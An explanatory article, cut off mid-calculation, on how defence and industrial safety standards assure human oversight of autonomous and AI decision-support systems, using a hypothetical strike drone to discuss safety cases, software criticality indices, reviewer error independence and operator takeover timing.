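# How standards and assurance frameworks treat human oversight of autonomous and military decision-support systems

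## What does it mean to assure a system in which people and machines share decisions?

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system has a required property such as safety. Defence ministries and aviation authorities require it before they allow an aircraft, a weapon or command software into service. Many of the systems they now assess divide decisions between software and people. The software finds a target, plans a route or ranks options, and a person approves the result, monitors it, or takes control when the software reaches its limits. This human role is usually called human oversight. Where an authority relies on oversight to keep a system safe or lawful, someone has to show that the person can do what the designers expect.

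An uncrewed aircraft patrolling a road in a war zone might use onboard software to find vehicles in the camera image and class them as military or civilian. When the software classes a vehicle as military, it proposes a strike to an operator in a distant ground station, who accepts or rejects it. The outcome depends on the classifier and the weapon, but also on the radio link, the screen, the operator's training and the orders in force that day. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), better known as Defence Standard 00-056, defines a system broadly enough that its elements can include personnel and procedures as well as equipment, and human oversight only makes sense as part of a system defined this way.

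### Verification, validation and certification

*Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop with six British regulatory and assurance bodies. It counts certification, compliance with standards, and verification and validation among the activities that provide assurance.

Verification checks that a system meets its requirements, while validation checks that those requirements were the right ones. The UK Ministry of Defence requires contractors to record evidence of both. Requirements about people are often harder to validate than to verify. For example, the operator's screen might have to show the vehicle for ten seconds before the accept button becomes active. A tester can verify this with a stopwatch, but testing the software can't show whether ten seconds is long enough for a tired person to tell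 a troop carrier from a bus.

Certification is a formal decision by an authority that a product meets stated requirements. The authority either grants a certificate or refuses it, although confidence in a product comes in degrees. If the requirements are poor, it can certify a system that deserves little confidence. In British defence procurement, the contractor supplies the evidence, but only an "accountable person", someone with the power to take executive decisions on safety, may judge that the risk to life is tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable". This phrase from British safety law means, roughly, that reducing the risk further would take time, trouble and money out of all proportion to the gain.

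### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces the practice to disasters including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. In *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), Loba, Salem and colleagues, who work on automated road vehicles, treat the safety case as one kind of assurance case; the same structure can support an argument about another property, such as security. They also hold that a collection of test results is not a case without an argument for how each result bears on the claim.

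Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes the usual form, in which a top-level goal states the key claim, a strategy spells out the inference, and subgoals lead down to the evidence. For the strike aircraft, a very small case might run like this:

- Claim: the aircraft strikes civilian vehicles by mistake no more often than the authority has agreed to tolerate.
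- Context: daylight, clear weather, a surveyed road network, one trained operator for each aircraft.
- Strategy: argue separately about each barrier between a wrong detection and the release of a weapon.
  - Subclaim: the classifier seldom labels a civilian vehicle as military. Evidence: test results on images from the same roads and seasons.
  - Subclaim: the operator rejects most wrong proposals. Evidence: simulator trials in which examiners insert wrong proposals without warning.
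  - Subclaim: no weapon leaves the aircraft without the operator's command. Evidence: analysis and test of the release circuit.

The subclaim about the operator must describe how the operator behaves in the cases where the classifier has failed. If *p* is the chance that the classifier labels a given civilian vehicle as military, and *q* is the chance that the operator accepts the resulting wrong proposal, then the chance of a wrongful strike on that vehicle is *p* × *q*. With *p* at 1 in 100 and *q* at 1 in 10, the result is 1 in 1,000. But the haze that misled the classifier will probably mislead the operator too. If the operator accepts half of the wrong proposals in haze, the chance rises to 1 in 200, and an assurer who measured *q* on clear images has understated the risk fivefold.

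A safety case must also withstand attempts to refute it. The UK Ministry of Defence requires engineering work that can detect "counter-evidence", meaning evidence that could refute a safety claim. *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2017) calls for an "indefeasible" argument, one that no realistic new information would overturn. A trial in which operators near the end of a shift approve wrong proposals would be counter-evidence against the small case above.

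The claim holds only in its stated context, so a flight at night would also fall outside it. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the ministry's guidance for its procurement teams, advises officials who go ahead with limits on use to consider how those limits will reach the people who need to know them and how they will be enforced. For example, the night shift would need to know that flights are restricted to daylight.

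### Rules about process, results and argument

Under a process rule, an authority sets the steps of development, such as which reviews to hold, which records to keep and how thoroughly to test. Civil aviation's software standard, DO-178C, is a process rule. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) describes the DO-178 series, which dates from the 1980s, as a collection of industrial best practices for keeping errors out of a system. The weakness, as *DesCert* (2022) points out, is that such activities affect safety only indirectly. For example, a team can follow every step and still build a screen that nobody can read in sunlight.

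A result rule sets a required outcome and leaves the method open. For the strike aircraft, it might limit wrongful strikes per thousand patrols. Compliance is hard to measure because failures rare enough to be tolerable are usually too rare to count before the system enters service.

An argument rule requires the developer to produce and defend a safety case. Defence Standard 00-056 largely works this way. The ministry does not prescribe methods, tools or techniques, and the contractor must justify its choices in the safety case. According to *ACCESS* (2024), safety certification in general is moving in this direction. The benefit is less certain than its advocates suggest. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* repeats an argument that the approach has significantly reduced accidents and deaths. *Towards Assessing Necessary Competence* (2014), however, discusses the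 concern that regulators need more competence to judge an argument than to apply a prescriptive standard, and proposes experiments to test it.

Few authorities rely on only one kind of rule. Loba and colleagues want a safety case to contain both a product argument, based on the vehicle's features, and a process argument, based on how its makers developed and assessed it. They also distinguish conformance, which is voluntary adherence to a standard, from compliance, which is forced adherence to a law. Following a standard becomes a matter of compliance when a regulator makes that standard compulsory.

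### In the loop, on the loop, and whose loop

With a human in the loop, a system cannot act until a person authorises the action. The strike aircraft described so far works this way. With a human on the loop, the aircraft would choose the vehicle and strike it by itself, while the operator watched and could stop it. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) recommends a human in the loop for discrete decisions with long periods between them, and a human on the loop where people may decide too slowly.

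A decision-support system gives a person information, rankings or recommendations but does not carry out the action. The same classifier becomes decision support if it runs on a headquarters computer with no connection to any weapon, and an officer reads its list of suspect vehicles and orders a strike by radio. The classifier makes the same mistakes as before, but there is no longer a release circuit to test, so that barrier in the safety case now consists of people and procedures.

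These labels describe a way of using a machine more than the machine itself. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* matches the two "loop" terms roughly to the American categories of semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapons, and gives the Altius drone as an example. Its maker, Anduril, has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each engagement. Evidence from one mode of use does not necessarily apply to the other.

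The word "loop" is also ambiguous. In engineering, it means a circuit of signals in which sensors report, a controller computes a correction, actuators apply it, and the sensors detect the effect. A person is in the loop if the signal passes through that person. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) finds this picture in early work on remotely supervised machines and argues that it fits decision systems badly, because the decision does not normally flow back to the sources of the information. The paper adds that in everyday speech, being "in the loop" means only being informed, with no expectation of action. The phrase can therefore describe both an operator who receives notices and one whose command releases the weapon.

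A commander is more likely to think of observe, orient, decide, act (OODA), the cycle in which the American pilot and strategist John Boyd summed up air combat. Boyd saw that the pilot who makes faster and more accurate decisions than the opponent has the advantage. Marra and McNeil (2013), in *Understanding "the Loop"*, hold that this is the loop people have in mind when they argue about drones. That looks doubtful as history, since DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, cites a 1965 NASA review that already sorted control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. It is more plausible as an account of how officers talk. However, JAPCC's *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, from a NATO-accredited air power centre, contains a warning that the OODA framing may put too much emphasis on speed and too little on decision quality.

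For a lawyer, a human's place in the loop is a question of who made the decision and who answers for it. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interviewee who worked on defence surveillance said that national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions, and so ruled out a human on the loop whatever the technology could do. The interviewee expected the legal framework to change rapidly in an active conflict.

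The commander, the engineer and the lawyer can disagree about the same operation. Suppose that at noon the operator authorises the aircraft to strike any military vehicle on the road for the next hour. The commander sees a human decision at the start of the cycle, and the engineer sees a controller that runs for an hour without human input. The lawyer has to work out whether the operator's judgement covers a lorry that appears at 12:50. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, argues that the answer depends on how one draws the loop and that the US Department of Defense should stop using the idea to evaluate AI. There is also no agreement on where to place the person who gives the initial order. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, counts that person as out of the loop.

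### Five kinds of handover

Wilson and colleagues propose plainer questions, such as whether the machine acts unless someone stops it, or acts only when someone tells it to. These questions concern handover, the passing of a decision or of control from machine to person, person to machine, or one operator to another. Five kinds of handover matter for assurance, and evidence that satisfies an authority about one may be useless for another.

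In an approval step, such as the strike proposal, the machine recommends an action and a person must authorise it before anything happens. If the operator does nothing, or the radio link drops, the aircraft does not release a weapon. The assurer has to show that no path through the circuits or software bypasses the operator. The assurer also has to show that the operator has the time, information and competence to reject a bad proposal, and does so often enough. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes this difficult. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that a person who treats the machine's suggestion as beyond challenge stops being a safeguard.

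Under a veto, the machine acts unless a person objects. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) calls this "finger on the button" control and separates it from the control that designers build in beforehand. The assurer needs to add up the time the operator takes to notice the machine's announcement, judge it and send a stop command, plus the time the command takes to cross the link, and check that the total is shorter than the warning before the weapon leaves. If an aircraft gives 20 seconds' warning, an operator who takes 5 seconds to notice and 10 to judge, over a link with a 2-second delay, has 3 seconds to spare. With a second aircraft to watch, the same operator might take 12 seconds to notice, and the veto would arrive 4 seconds late. The assurer therefore needs to use the slow cases rather than average times. Losing the link is also more dangerous with a veto than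 with an approval step, because the aircraft will go ahead unless its designers have made it hold fire.

Sometimes the machine reaches a limit and signals for a person to take over. For example, when cloud covers the road, the aircraft can no longer navigate by camera, and an alarm sounds in the ground station. The assurer has to show that the software detects its own limit early enough, that somebody is at the desk, and that this person can understand the situation after perhaps an hour with nothing to do. The system also needs a fallback state, which it enters by itself when it cannot continue and nobody takes over. In this case, the aircraft might climb to a holding pattern.

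Control can also pass from the operator to the software, as when an operator steers an aircraft towards a hillside and the software overrides the command. Here the software protects against a danger the operator has created, so evidence of the operator's vigilance counts for little. The assurer has to show that the software seldom fails to intervene when the danger is real and seldom intervenes when it is not, and that the operator can tell whether the software is flying the aircraft and can take back control.

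On a long patrol, control also passes between operators, at a change of shift or from one ground station to another. The assurer has to show that exactly one operator holds control at every moment and that both stations have the same settings. The incoming operator must also learn what the outgoing one knew, and this can go wrong even when the software has no fault. For instance, the outgoing operator may not mention that a strike proposal is still open, or that the white building by the junction is a school.

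Regulators at a workshop on inspection robots, described by Abeywickrama and colleagues, asked for this kind of evidence. They wanted guarantees that operators can intervene when needed, measures against foreseeable misuse, and an assurance case that covers every mode of operation, including fallback modes. Since one patrol may contain all five handovers, the assurer needs a function allocation, which records how tasks and decisions are divided between people and machines in each mode.

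The rules themselves come from four groups of issuers.

| Who issues the rules | Examples | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Safety engineers, through professional and industry groups | Assurance Case Working Group, RTCA | Argument notations, guidance and development standards |
| Airworthiness authorities | US Federal Aviation Administration, European Union Aviation Safety Agency, UK Military Aviation Authority | Airworthiness regulations and certification requirements |
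| Defence ministries | US Department of Defense, UK Ministry of Defence | Weapons policies and safety standards for contracts |
| International standards bodies | International Organization for Standardization, International Electrotechnical Commission | Voluntary standards, which a law or contract can make binding |

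## How much do safety standards rely on the human operator?

American contractors start from a set of tables in the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012), unlike British contractors under Defence Standard 00-056. The tables set the level of rigour for each piece of software, meaning how much analysis and testing its developers must do. That amount depends partly on whether anyone can step in before the software causes harm, so having an operator can reduce it.

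### Severity, probability and the ranking of safeguards

A hazard is a condition that could lead to a mishap, an unintended event that causes death, injury, damage or loss. Engineers place each possible mishap in one of four severity categories. A mishap is catastrophic if it causes a death, a permanent total disability or a loss of $10 million or more. It is critical if it causes a permanent partial disability, injuries that put three or more people in hospital, or a loss of at least $1 million. It is marginal if it causes lost working days or a loss of at least $100,000, and negligible if it is less severe than that.

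If a strike aircraft's software mistakes a bus for a troop carrier and the aircraft destroys it, the mishap is catastrophic. Slides from the US National Defense Industrial Association describe a September 2023 update that explicitly brings civilian harm into the safety reviews of future weapons.

Engineers then estimate how likely the mishap is. The standard has six probability levels, from frequent to eliminated, and an appendix gives example figures for them. With those figures, a catastrophic mishap is rated high risk at a probability of 1 in 1,000 or more, serious risk from there down to 1 in a million, and medium risk below that. The programme decides the unit of measurement, for instance per flight or per missile firing. A designated official must accept the remaining risk before the programme exposes anyone to it.

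Engineers reduce a risk by working through measures in decreasing order of effectiveness. They first try to design the hazard out, then to change the design so that a mishap is less likely or less severe, then to add engineered devices such as interlocks. Warnings to the operator come fourth, which makes a person who responds to a warning one of the weaker safeguards. Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment come last, and programmes should avoid relying on these alone for catastrophic and critical hazards. Neither training nor warnings can make a hazard count as "eliminated".

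### Five degrees of software control

The probability step does not work well for software. The Department of Defense holds that the failure probability of a single software function is difficult to determine and cannot be obtained from historical data. Engineers have the same problem when they draw fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back to combinations of failures. Under the services' joint handbook, as quoted in NDIA slides, engineers should set the probability of a software error to one unless some analysis supports a lower figure.

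The standard therefore replaces probability with a software control category, which ranks how much control the software has over a hazard. It calls whoever or whatever can intervene a "control entity", which need not be a person.

| Control category | What the software does | What stands between an error and a mishap |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware that could cause harm | No control entity can detect the error and intervene safely |
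| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls such hardware, or displays information on which an operator must act immediately | Independent safety mechanisms with time to intervene, or the operator's prescribed action |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a control entity must complete, or supplies safety-critical information for critical decisions | Redundant, independent mechanisms for each hazardous condition |
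| 4. Influential | Supplies safety-related information for an operator's decisions | No operator action is necessary to avoid a mishap |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls hazardous hardware nor supplies information that matters for safety | Not applicable |

A matrix combines the control category with the severity of the mishap to give a software criticality index from 1 to 5.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
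|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, the programme must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety in depth. Index 2 drops the analysis of the code, and index 3 also drops the analysis of the design. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires nothing further. A low index therefore calls for more work but does not make the software unacceptable. Programmes can find the detailed tasks in guidance such as JS-SSA's *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), from the American services' joint software safety authorities.

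A programme can skip tasks, but at index 1 it must then record the software's contribution to risk as high. The programme manager either pays for the missing work or asks for formal acceptance of a high risk. The recorded contribution is serious at index 2, medium at index 3 and low at index 4.

### One function, three designs

Suppose first that the strike aircraft acts alone. It classifies a vehicle as military and releases a weapon before anyone can object. The software is in category 1 and the mishap is catastrophic, so the index is 1.

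If the aircraft instead announced each strike 20 seconds ahead, and that gave an operator time to judge and veto it, the software would move to category 2, but the index would still be 1. The developers would have to analyse the code just as they would with no operator. Moving from category 1 to category 2 changes the index only for critical mishaps. For example, if the worst a robotic loader could do is crush someone's hand, a supervisor with time to stop it would change the index from 1 to the less stringent 2.

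The standard's note on category 2 displays assumes that the time available "does not exceed" the time an adequate response requires. Read literally, this means the operator has just enough time or too little. The intended meaning is probably the reverse, but an assurer who relies on the category should measure both times.

In the third design, the software only advises. Either the operator must authorise each strike, or an officer orders one from the headquarters list. Category 3 seems to fit both arrangements, and it lowers the index to 2, so the developers no longer have to analyse the code.

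However, category 3 also requires redundant, independent protection against each hazardous condition. An operator who checks the classifier's image is at most one such protection. If there is no other, the design does not meet the description of category 3. The cautious choice is then category 2, which brings the index back to 1. A second sensor of a different type, with software that blocks the release when the two disagree, would greatly strengthen the claim to category 3.

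The standard's definitions, read carefully, rule out category 4 for the headquarters list. That category covers software that supplies "safety-related" information, which concerns only marginal or negligible mishaps, and a mistaken strike is neither. Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021), in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, also hold that category 3 is the safest category possible for software that supplies safety-critical information about a catastrophic hazard. But the matrix still has a cell for category 4 and catastrophic severity, and a team that is less cautious or under pressure might use it because the software only informs a decision. The index would then be 3, with no analysis of design or code.

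### How industrial standards credit an operator

Standards for industrial plants quantify the operator's contribution to safety. IEC 61508 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants such as refineries. Both rate a safeguard by how often it fails when needed. A safeguard that fails one time in ten has a risk reduction factor of ten, meaning it cuts the frequency of accidents to a tenth.

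IEC 61508 accepts that a person can form part of a safety system, though it does not cover human factors in detail. Under IEC 61511, a company may claim that protection running through a plant's ordinary control system reduces risk by a factor of at most ten, unless it designs and manages that system to the standard's full requirements. Many operator alarms come from that system, so the limit also covers the operator's response to them. EEMUA 191, a widely used industry guide to alarm systems, advises against claiming that any operator action fails less often than once in 100 times, however simple the action and however many alarms prompt it.

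If pressure in a vessel rises dangerously once in ten years, and the operator's response to the alarm is counted as reducing the risk tenfold, the company may assume one accident in 100 years. If its target is one in 10,000 years, it needs a further hundredfold reduction from another safeguard, such as an automatic shutdown valve. The alarm must also be independent of the original fault. If a failed controller causes the rise in pressure, an alarm that depends on the same controller may never sound, so the company should not count the operator's response as reducing the risk.

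MIL-STD-882E has no such limit, and one of its appendices gives the operator more credit than the ranking of safeguards in its main text does. The appendix, which is guidance, includes example criteria for rating a software defect that could contribute to a catastrophic or critical mishap. The risk is high if no independent interlock remains to prevent the mishap, serious if one interlock "or human action" remains, medium if two remain, and low if three remain. The criteria therefore count a human action the same as an interlock and set no minimum reliability for either.

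### Why independence is the weak premise

Suppose that a machine makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 uses, and that a reviewer misses one error in ten. The chance that an error gets through is

1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000.

As with the strike aircraft in haze, the miss rate has to come from the errors that the machine actually makes. If those are the hard cases and the reviewer misses half of them, the result is

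1/1,000 × 1/2 = 1/2,000.

The reviewer's risk reduction factor has fallen from ten to two. Applying the industrial limit would not have revealed the mistake, because the limit allows a claim of ten.

A trial that plants errors for a reviewer to find can look fair and still give a misleading miss rate. Suppose 90 of every 100 planted errors are easy to spot and 10 are hard. A reviewer who misses 1 in 18 of the easy errors and half of the hard ones misses five of each, so the examiners report a miss rate of 10%. That rate holds in service only if the machine's errors have the same mix of easy and hard.

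The mixture of easy and hard errors also changes as the machine improves. Over a million uses, a machine that errs once in 1,000 uses makes 1,000 errors. With the mixture from the trial, 900 are easy and 100 are hard, and the reviewer misses 50 of each. If the developers eliminate every easy error, the machine errs a tenth as often, but the reviewer still misses 50 of the 100 hard errors. The number that get through falls from 100 to 50, whereas an assurer who kept using the old miss rate of one in ten would expect it to fall to 10.

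The example probability bands in MIL-STD-882E are too wide to distinguish 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 2,000. Both fall in the "remote" band, which runs from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, so a catastrophic mishap is rated a "serious" risk either way. An official who sees only the risk level would not learn that the estimate was wrong by a factor of five.

A reviewer and a machine can fail together because a case is hard for both, or because the reviewer sees the machine's label before studying the image and starts from that answer. A second reviewer may not help much. Two people who each miss one error in ten would together miss one in a hundred if their mistakes were independent, but if both look at the same blurred image, the second may miss nearly every error the first missed. The assurer therefore needs to test the machine and reviewers together on realistic machine errors instead of multiplying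 their separate error rates.

### Machine learning and the incentive to add a person

Machine learning gives developers a new reason to put a person in the design. Engineers can review conventional code line by line and test whether each condition in a decision affects the outcome. Nagy and Sivapragasam, who work on US Navy weapons research and system safety, argue that these methods do not work on a trained model, and that testing every possible input would take too long even for small systems. Developers therefore probably cannot complete all the required tasks for a learned function that is at index 1 and could cause a catastrophic mishap. Kroll and Berzins (2022) also point out in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* that traditional techniques compare software with a specification, whereas a learned system's specification is often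 only implicit in its data.

Nagy and Sivapragasam recommend reducing the software's autonomy until it reaches category 3. Nagy and Miller (2021) describe the incentive more bluntly in *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety*. They write that if designers modify a function "to include human involvement", its criticality falls and the code check is no longer necessary. Miller and Nagy's related slides, *Using Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence (AI) System Safety*, describe less autonomy as the way to avoid code review. These are individual researchers' views and not Navy policy.

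The claim is also too broad. When a mishap would be catastrophic, an operator's ability to intervene still leaves the software in category 2 and the index at 1, so the code check is still required. Only a design that meets the stricter conditions of category 3 avoids the check.

Nagy and Miller offer a method for deciding where a person could help. In their fictional example, two robots carry hazardous packages to a recipient whom they identify by image recognition. Analysts break the mission into tasks and use a colour code to rate how well the robot or the person can do each one. They then check whether the person can observe the robot's state, predict its next move and direct it. The operator's screen lets the user verify the recipient visually, cancel the delivery, take manual control or switch from machine learning to a traditional method of recognition. These options are more useful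 than an approval button alone. The researchers admit that the colour ratings are subjective, and they list operators trusting the system too much as a failure mode. A design that adds a person to reduce criticality is exposed to that failure.

Other guidance is intended to replace the missing code analysis. *Tips for CDRLs/requirements when acquiring/developing AI-enabled systems* (Nagy, 2022) sets out fourteen rigour tasks for AI across five stages of development. *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023) lists these stages as requirements, architecture, algorithm design, algorithm code and testing. Each task contains questions that help developers judge the function's safety and reliability. Which tasks apply depends on the confidence developers need. For military aircraft, the US Air Force's *Using AI/Complex Functions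 to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022) describes what programme offices should expect when they adapt certification criteria to AI.

The US Army has started to adapt the categories themselves. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) describes an update to the software safety rules of the Army's Aviation and Missile Command. The update covers the criteria for severity and control authority and the method for setting the level of rigour. The office expected to assess only AI whose decisions a person can override.

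Mutuel also recommends system-theoretic process analysis, which treats operators as controllers whose actions can create hazards. Analysts consider four ways a control action can be unsafe: the controller omits it, takes it when it causes harm, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. An operator with a veto over the strike aircraft might fail to stop an attack on a bus, or might veto it only after the aircraft has released its weapon. The analysts then look for causes in training, doctrine and displays as well as in the software. Mutuel calls such methods a partial solution.

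No revised edition of MIL-STD-882E has yet settled these questions. Green describes a January 2021 draft of the next edition, 882F, whose cover letter called the existing guidance on AI "woefully lacking". The draft included a separate but unfinished criticality index for AI. DeLuca and Vega (2024) report in *MIL-STD-882E* that a Pentagon working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and was still considering whether to revise it, cancel it or replace it with a civilian standard. If the defence standards council approved a revision, the Air Force would prepare 882F in increments, followed by 882G.

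The Pentagon issued Change 1 to MIL-STD-882E in September 2023 to add civilian harm mitigation. In June 2026, GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), an entry in a commercial catalogue of standards, still listed that version as current. OUSD(R&E)'s *System Safety Engineering*, a web page of the Pentagon's research and engineering office, also names 882E as the standard and lists the working group updating it.

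### Does a reviewer justify less scrutiny of the software?

The categories arguably under-classify advisory software. An officer who accepts a wrong label from the headquarters list can cause the same deaths as an aircraft that acts alone, yet a team that places the list in category 4 avoids both design and code analysis. The standard has a graded scale for how closely to examine software, but none for examining the human reviewer whose presence reduces that scrutiny. A programme could therefore do less software analysis without doing any more to find out how well the reviewer performs.

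Defenders can reply that an independent check does reduce risk, and that a standard which ignored it would waste effort. Even the reviewer who misses half of the hard errors stops 500 of the 1,000 dangerous errors in a million uses. Engineers have limited time, and it makes sense to spend more of it on software that nobody can stop. The Department of Defense also requires programmes to validate that every safeguard they select is effective, so they cannot simply assume that the reviewer works. Its appendix lists training, demonstrations and tests as ways to verify the operator's part.

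The reply justifies counting a tested reviewer when estimating the risk. It is a weaker reason to analyse the software less, because that analysis helps show which errors the machine is likely to make. Without it, the examiners may not know which errors to plant when they test the reviewer.

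## How can a safety case show that a person will take over in time?

A reviewer checking a list at headquarters can often take another minute over a doubtful entry, but an operator taking over an aircraft usually can't, because it keeps moving while they work out what has gone wrong. A safety case that relies on a takeover needs several claims, each with its own evidence, to show that a person will do the right thing before a deadline.

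Suppose cloud hides the road from the strike aircraft's camera, as in the earlier example, but this time the aircraft is in a valley. When the alarm sounds, the operator has to look up, see that the aircraft is heading for a ridge, decide to climb and send the command.

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The software detects that it needs help | Flight and simulator tests at the edge of its limits, including gradual changes | The image fades slowly and the software keeps reporting a good position |
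| The alert reaches the ground station | Tests of the link and the alarm with deliberate faults | The fault that stops navigation also stops the alarm |
| The operator notices | Unannounced alarms late in real shifts | The operator is absent, asleep or used to false alarms |
| The operator understands | Trials in which operators explain the situation and predict the aircraft's path | The screen shows the navigation failure but not the ridge |
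| The operator decides correctly and acts | Trials in which different situations call for different actions | Operators seldom fly by hand and have lost the skill |
| The action works | Tests from the operator's controls to the aircraft's response, in every mode | The software still has control and ignores the command |
| All of this fits the time available | Measured times for the whole sequence in the worst permitted conditions | Slow responses are more common than the trials suggested |

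Each claim assumes that the ones above it hold. For example, a trial that starts timing at the alarm measures how quickly the operator responds, but gives no evidence about occasions when the alarm should have sounded and didn't.

### Detecting the limit

Developers define an operational design domain, the conditions under which they have designed a system and shown that it works. The software has to detect the edge of those conditions. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, a University of York method by Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), requires separate evidence for this. Developers must examine how the system behaves when it approaches the edge from inside, crosses it, approaches it from outside and comes back in. In each case, the system might detect the edge too early or too late, miss it, report one that isn't there, or keep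 relying on an outdated result for too long.

The boundary between conditions a system can and cannot handle is often blurred. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a farm robot that can work in rain but not in snow. As the rain turns to sleet and then to snow, the robot has no clear point at which to stop. Sensors are also noisy and slow, so developers need a margin. A drone that can fly in winds below 15 km/h, with gusts of up to 20 km/h, might use a simple limit of 12 km/h instead. Since tests can only sample a complicated boundary, Hawkins and colleagues suggest that developers may also need simulation and analysis.

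A margin gives the operator more warning but also more unnecessary alarms. If the strike aircraft alerts the operator to every small patch of cloud, the operator will come to assume that the alarms are not serious and respond more slowly. An assurer should therefore measure operators' responses at the detection threshold the aircraft will use in service, and measure them again if the developers change it.

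### Noticing, understanding and deciding

Monitoring is dull, and Hawkins and colleagues warn that people who do it often miss the need to intervene. A reliable machine can make this worse. The UN rule on driver assistance warns that drivers are likely to trust a better system more and supervise it less over time. The software's good record is therefore weak evidence that a person will take over quickly.

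An operator can silence an alarm in a second but take longer to understand where the hazard is. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) includes a small study of the interval between an alert and a human override on an autonomous vessel. Remote operators thought aloud while they supervised, then gave short interviews. The researchers analysed the results using three levels of awareness: perceiving the situation, comprehending it and projecting what will happen next. Such a study can reveal what information a screen lacks, but five sessions are too few to establish how often operators would fail.

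Operators need skill to make good decisions, but automation gives them less practice. *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* (2023) notes that people who are less involved in normal operation may get less exposure to tasks such as responding to the unexpected. Hawkins and colleagues add that handovers generally come in difficult or unusual situations, when the operator needs more skill than usual. An operator may also take over unnecessarily because they misread what a safely behaving aircraft is doing. Trials should include such cases, because otherwise they will reward operators who take control at every alarm.

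The workshop's experts also object to giving people whatever tasks the machine can't do. In their example, the technology handles situations *a* and *b*, and an operator has to intervene in *c*. They suggest that people might instead prevent the situations that disrupt the machine. The strike aircraft's operator could check the forecast and avoid the valley when cloud is likely, which would replace an urgent takeover with an unhurried decision before take-off.

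### What ISO/IEC asks of a control transfer

*Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC TS 8200, 2024) deals mainly with the machine's side of the handover. It requires a controllable system to represent its state to a controller and to accept and execute the controller's instructions. The controller can be a person or another external agent.

A state is a stage of the system's operation, such as navigating by camera or holding position. ISO/IEC recommends that qualified people be able to observe each state, and that each state last long enough for them to test it and act on it. It classes uncertain states as unsafe, so if the ground station can't show whether the aircraft can still determine its position, the assurer should treat the aircraft as unsafe, even if it is on course.

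ISO/IEC divides a transfer of control into disengagement, in which one controller releases the controls, and engagement, in which another takes them over. When an aircraft is heading for a ridge, an operator can complete the transfer by pressing "take control", but the aircraft stays on course for the ridge until the operator commands a climb. A developer who reports only the time to press the button therefore leaves out the part of the response that changes the flight path.

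The specification also covers the time and resources a transfer takes and its side effects. Designers should remove or reduce uncertainty on both sides. For example, the aircraft may have no way to detect whether anyone has received its alert, while two operators may each think that the other is responding. Verification includes functional tests, which check whether a transfer works, and non-functional tests of properties such as speed. According to the introduction, a transfer should ideally stay within "reasonable" limits of time, space, energy and complexity, but developers have to work out what is reasonable for their own system.

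ISO/IEC calls controllability a technical prerequisite for human oversight. A system could meet both conditions with no operator present, so compliance supports the claims about the alert and the command more than the claims about the operator.

ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), extends TS 8200 to human control and monitoring. Standards catalogues list it only as a draft. The German public enquiry ran until 16 February 2026, and the British Standards Institution (BSI) lists the draft of 24 November 2025 under *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025). BSI also released a draft European standard on human oversight for comment in July 2026, as part 3 of the *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

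### The timing condition

Let *T* be the total time from the moment the system needs help until the person's action has worked. Let *A* be the time available before harm becomes unavoidable. The timing claim is

P(*T* > *A*) ≤ *ε*,

where *ε* is the largest share of late takeovers that the authority will tolerate. As with the veto, an average response time can't support this claim.

These figures are illustrative. The aircraft flies at 30 metres per second and loses sight of the road 600 metres before the ridge, so *A* is 20 seconds. The software takes 4 seconds to confirm the problem. The alert and the command take a total of 2 seconds to cross the link, and the aircraft needs 4 seconds to climb clear. That leaves the operator 10 seconds to notice, understand, decide and act.

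Suppose that the operator's response time *R* follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Most responses are then fairly quick, but a long tail of them is slow. With a median of 4 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.6, the chance that a response takes longer than *t* seconds is

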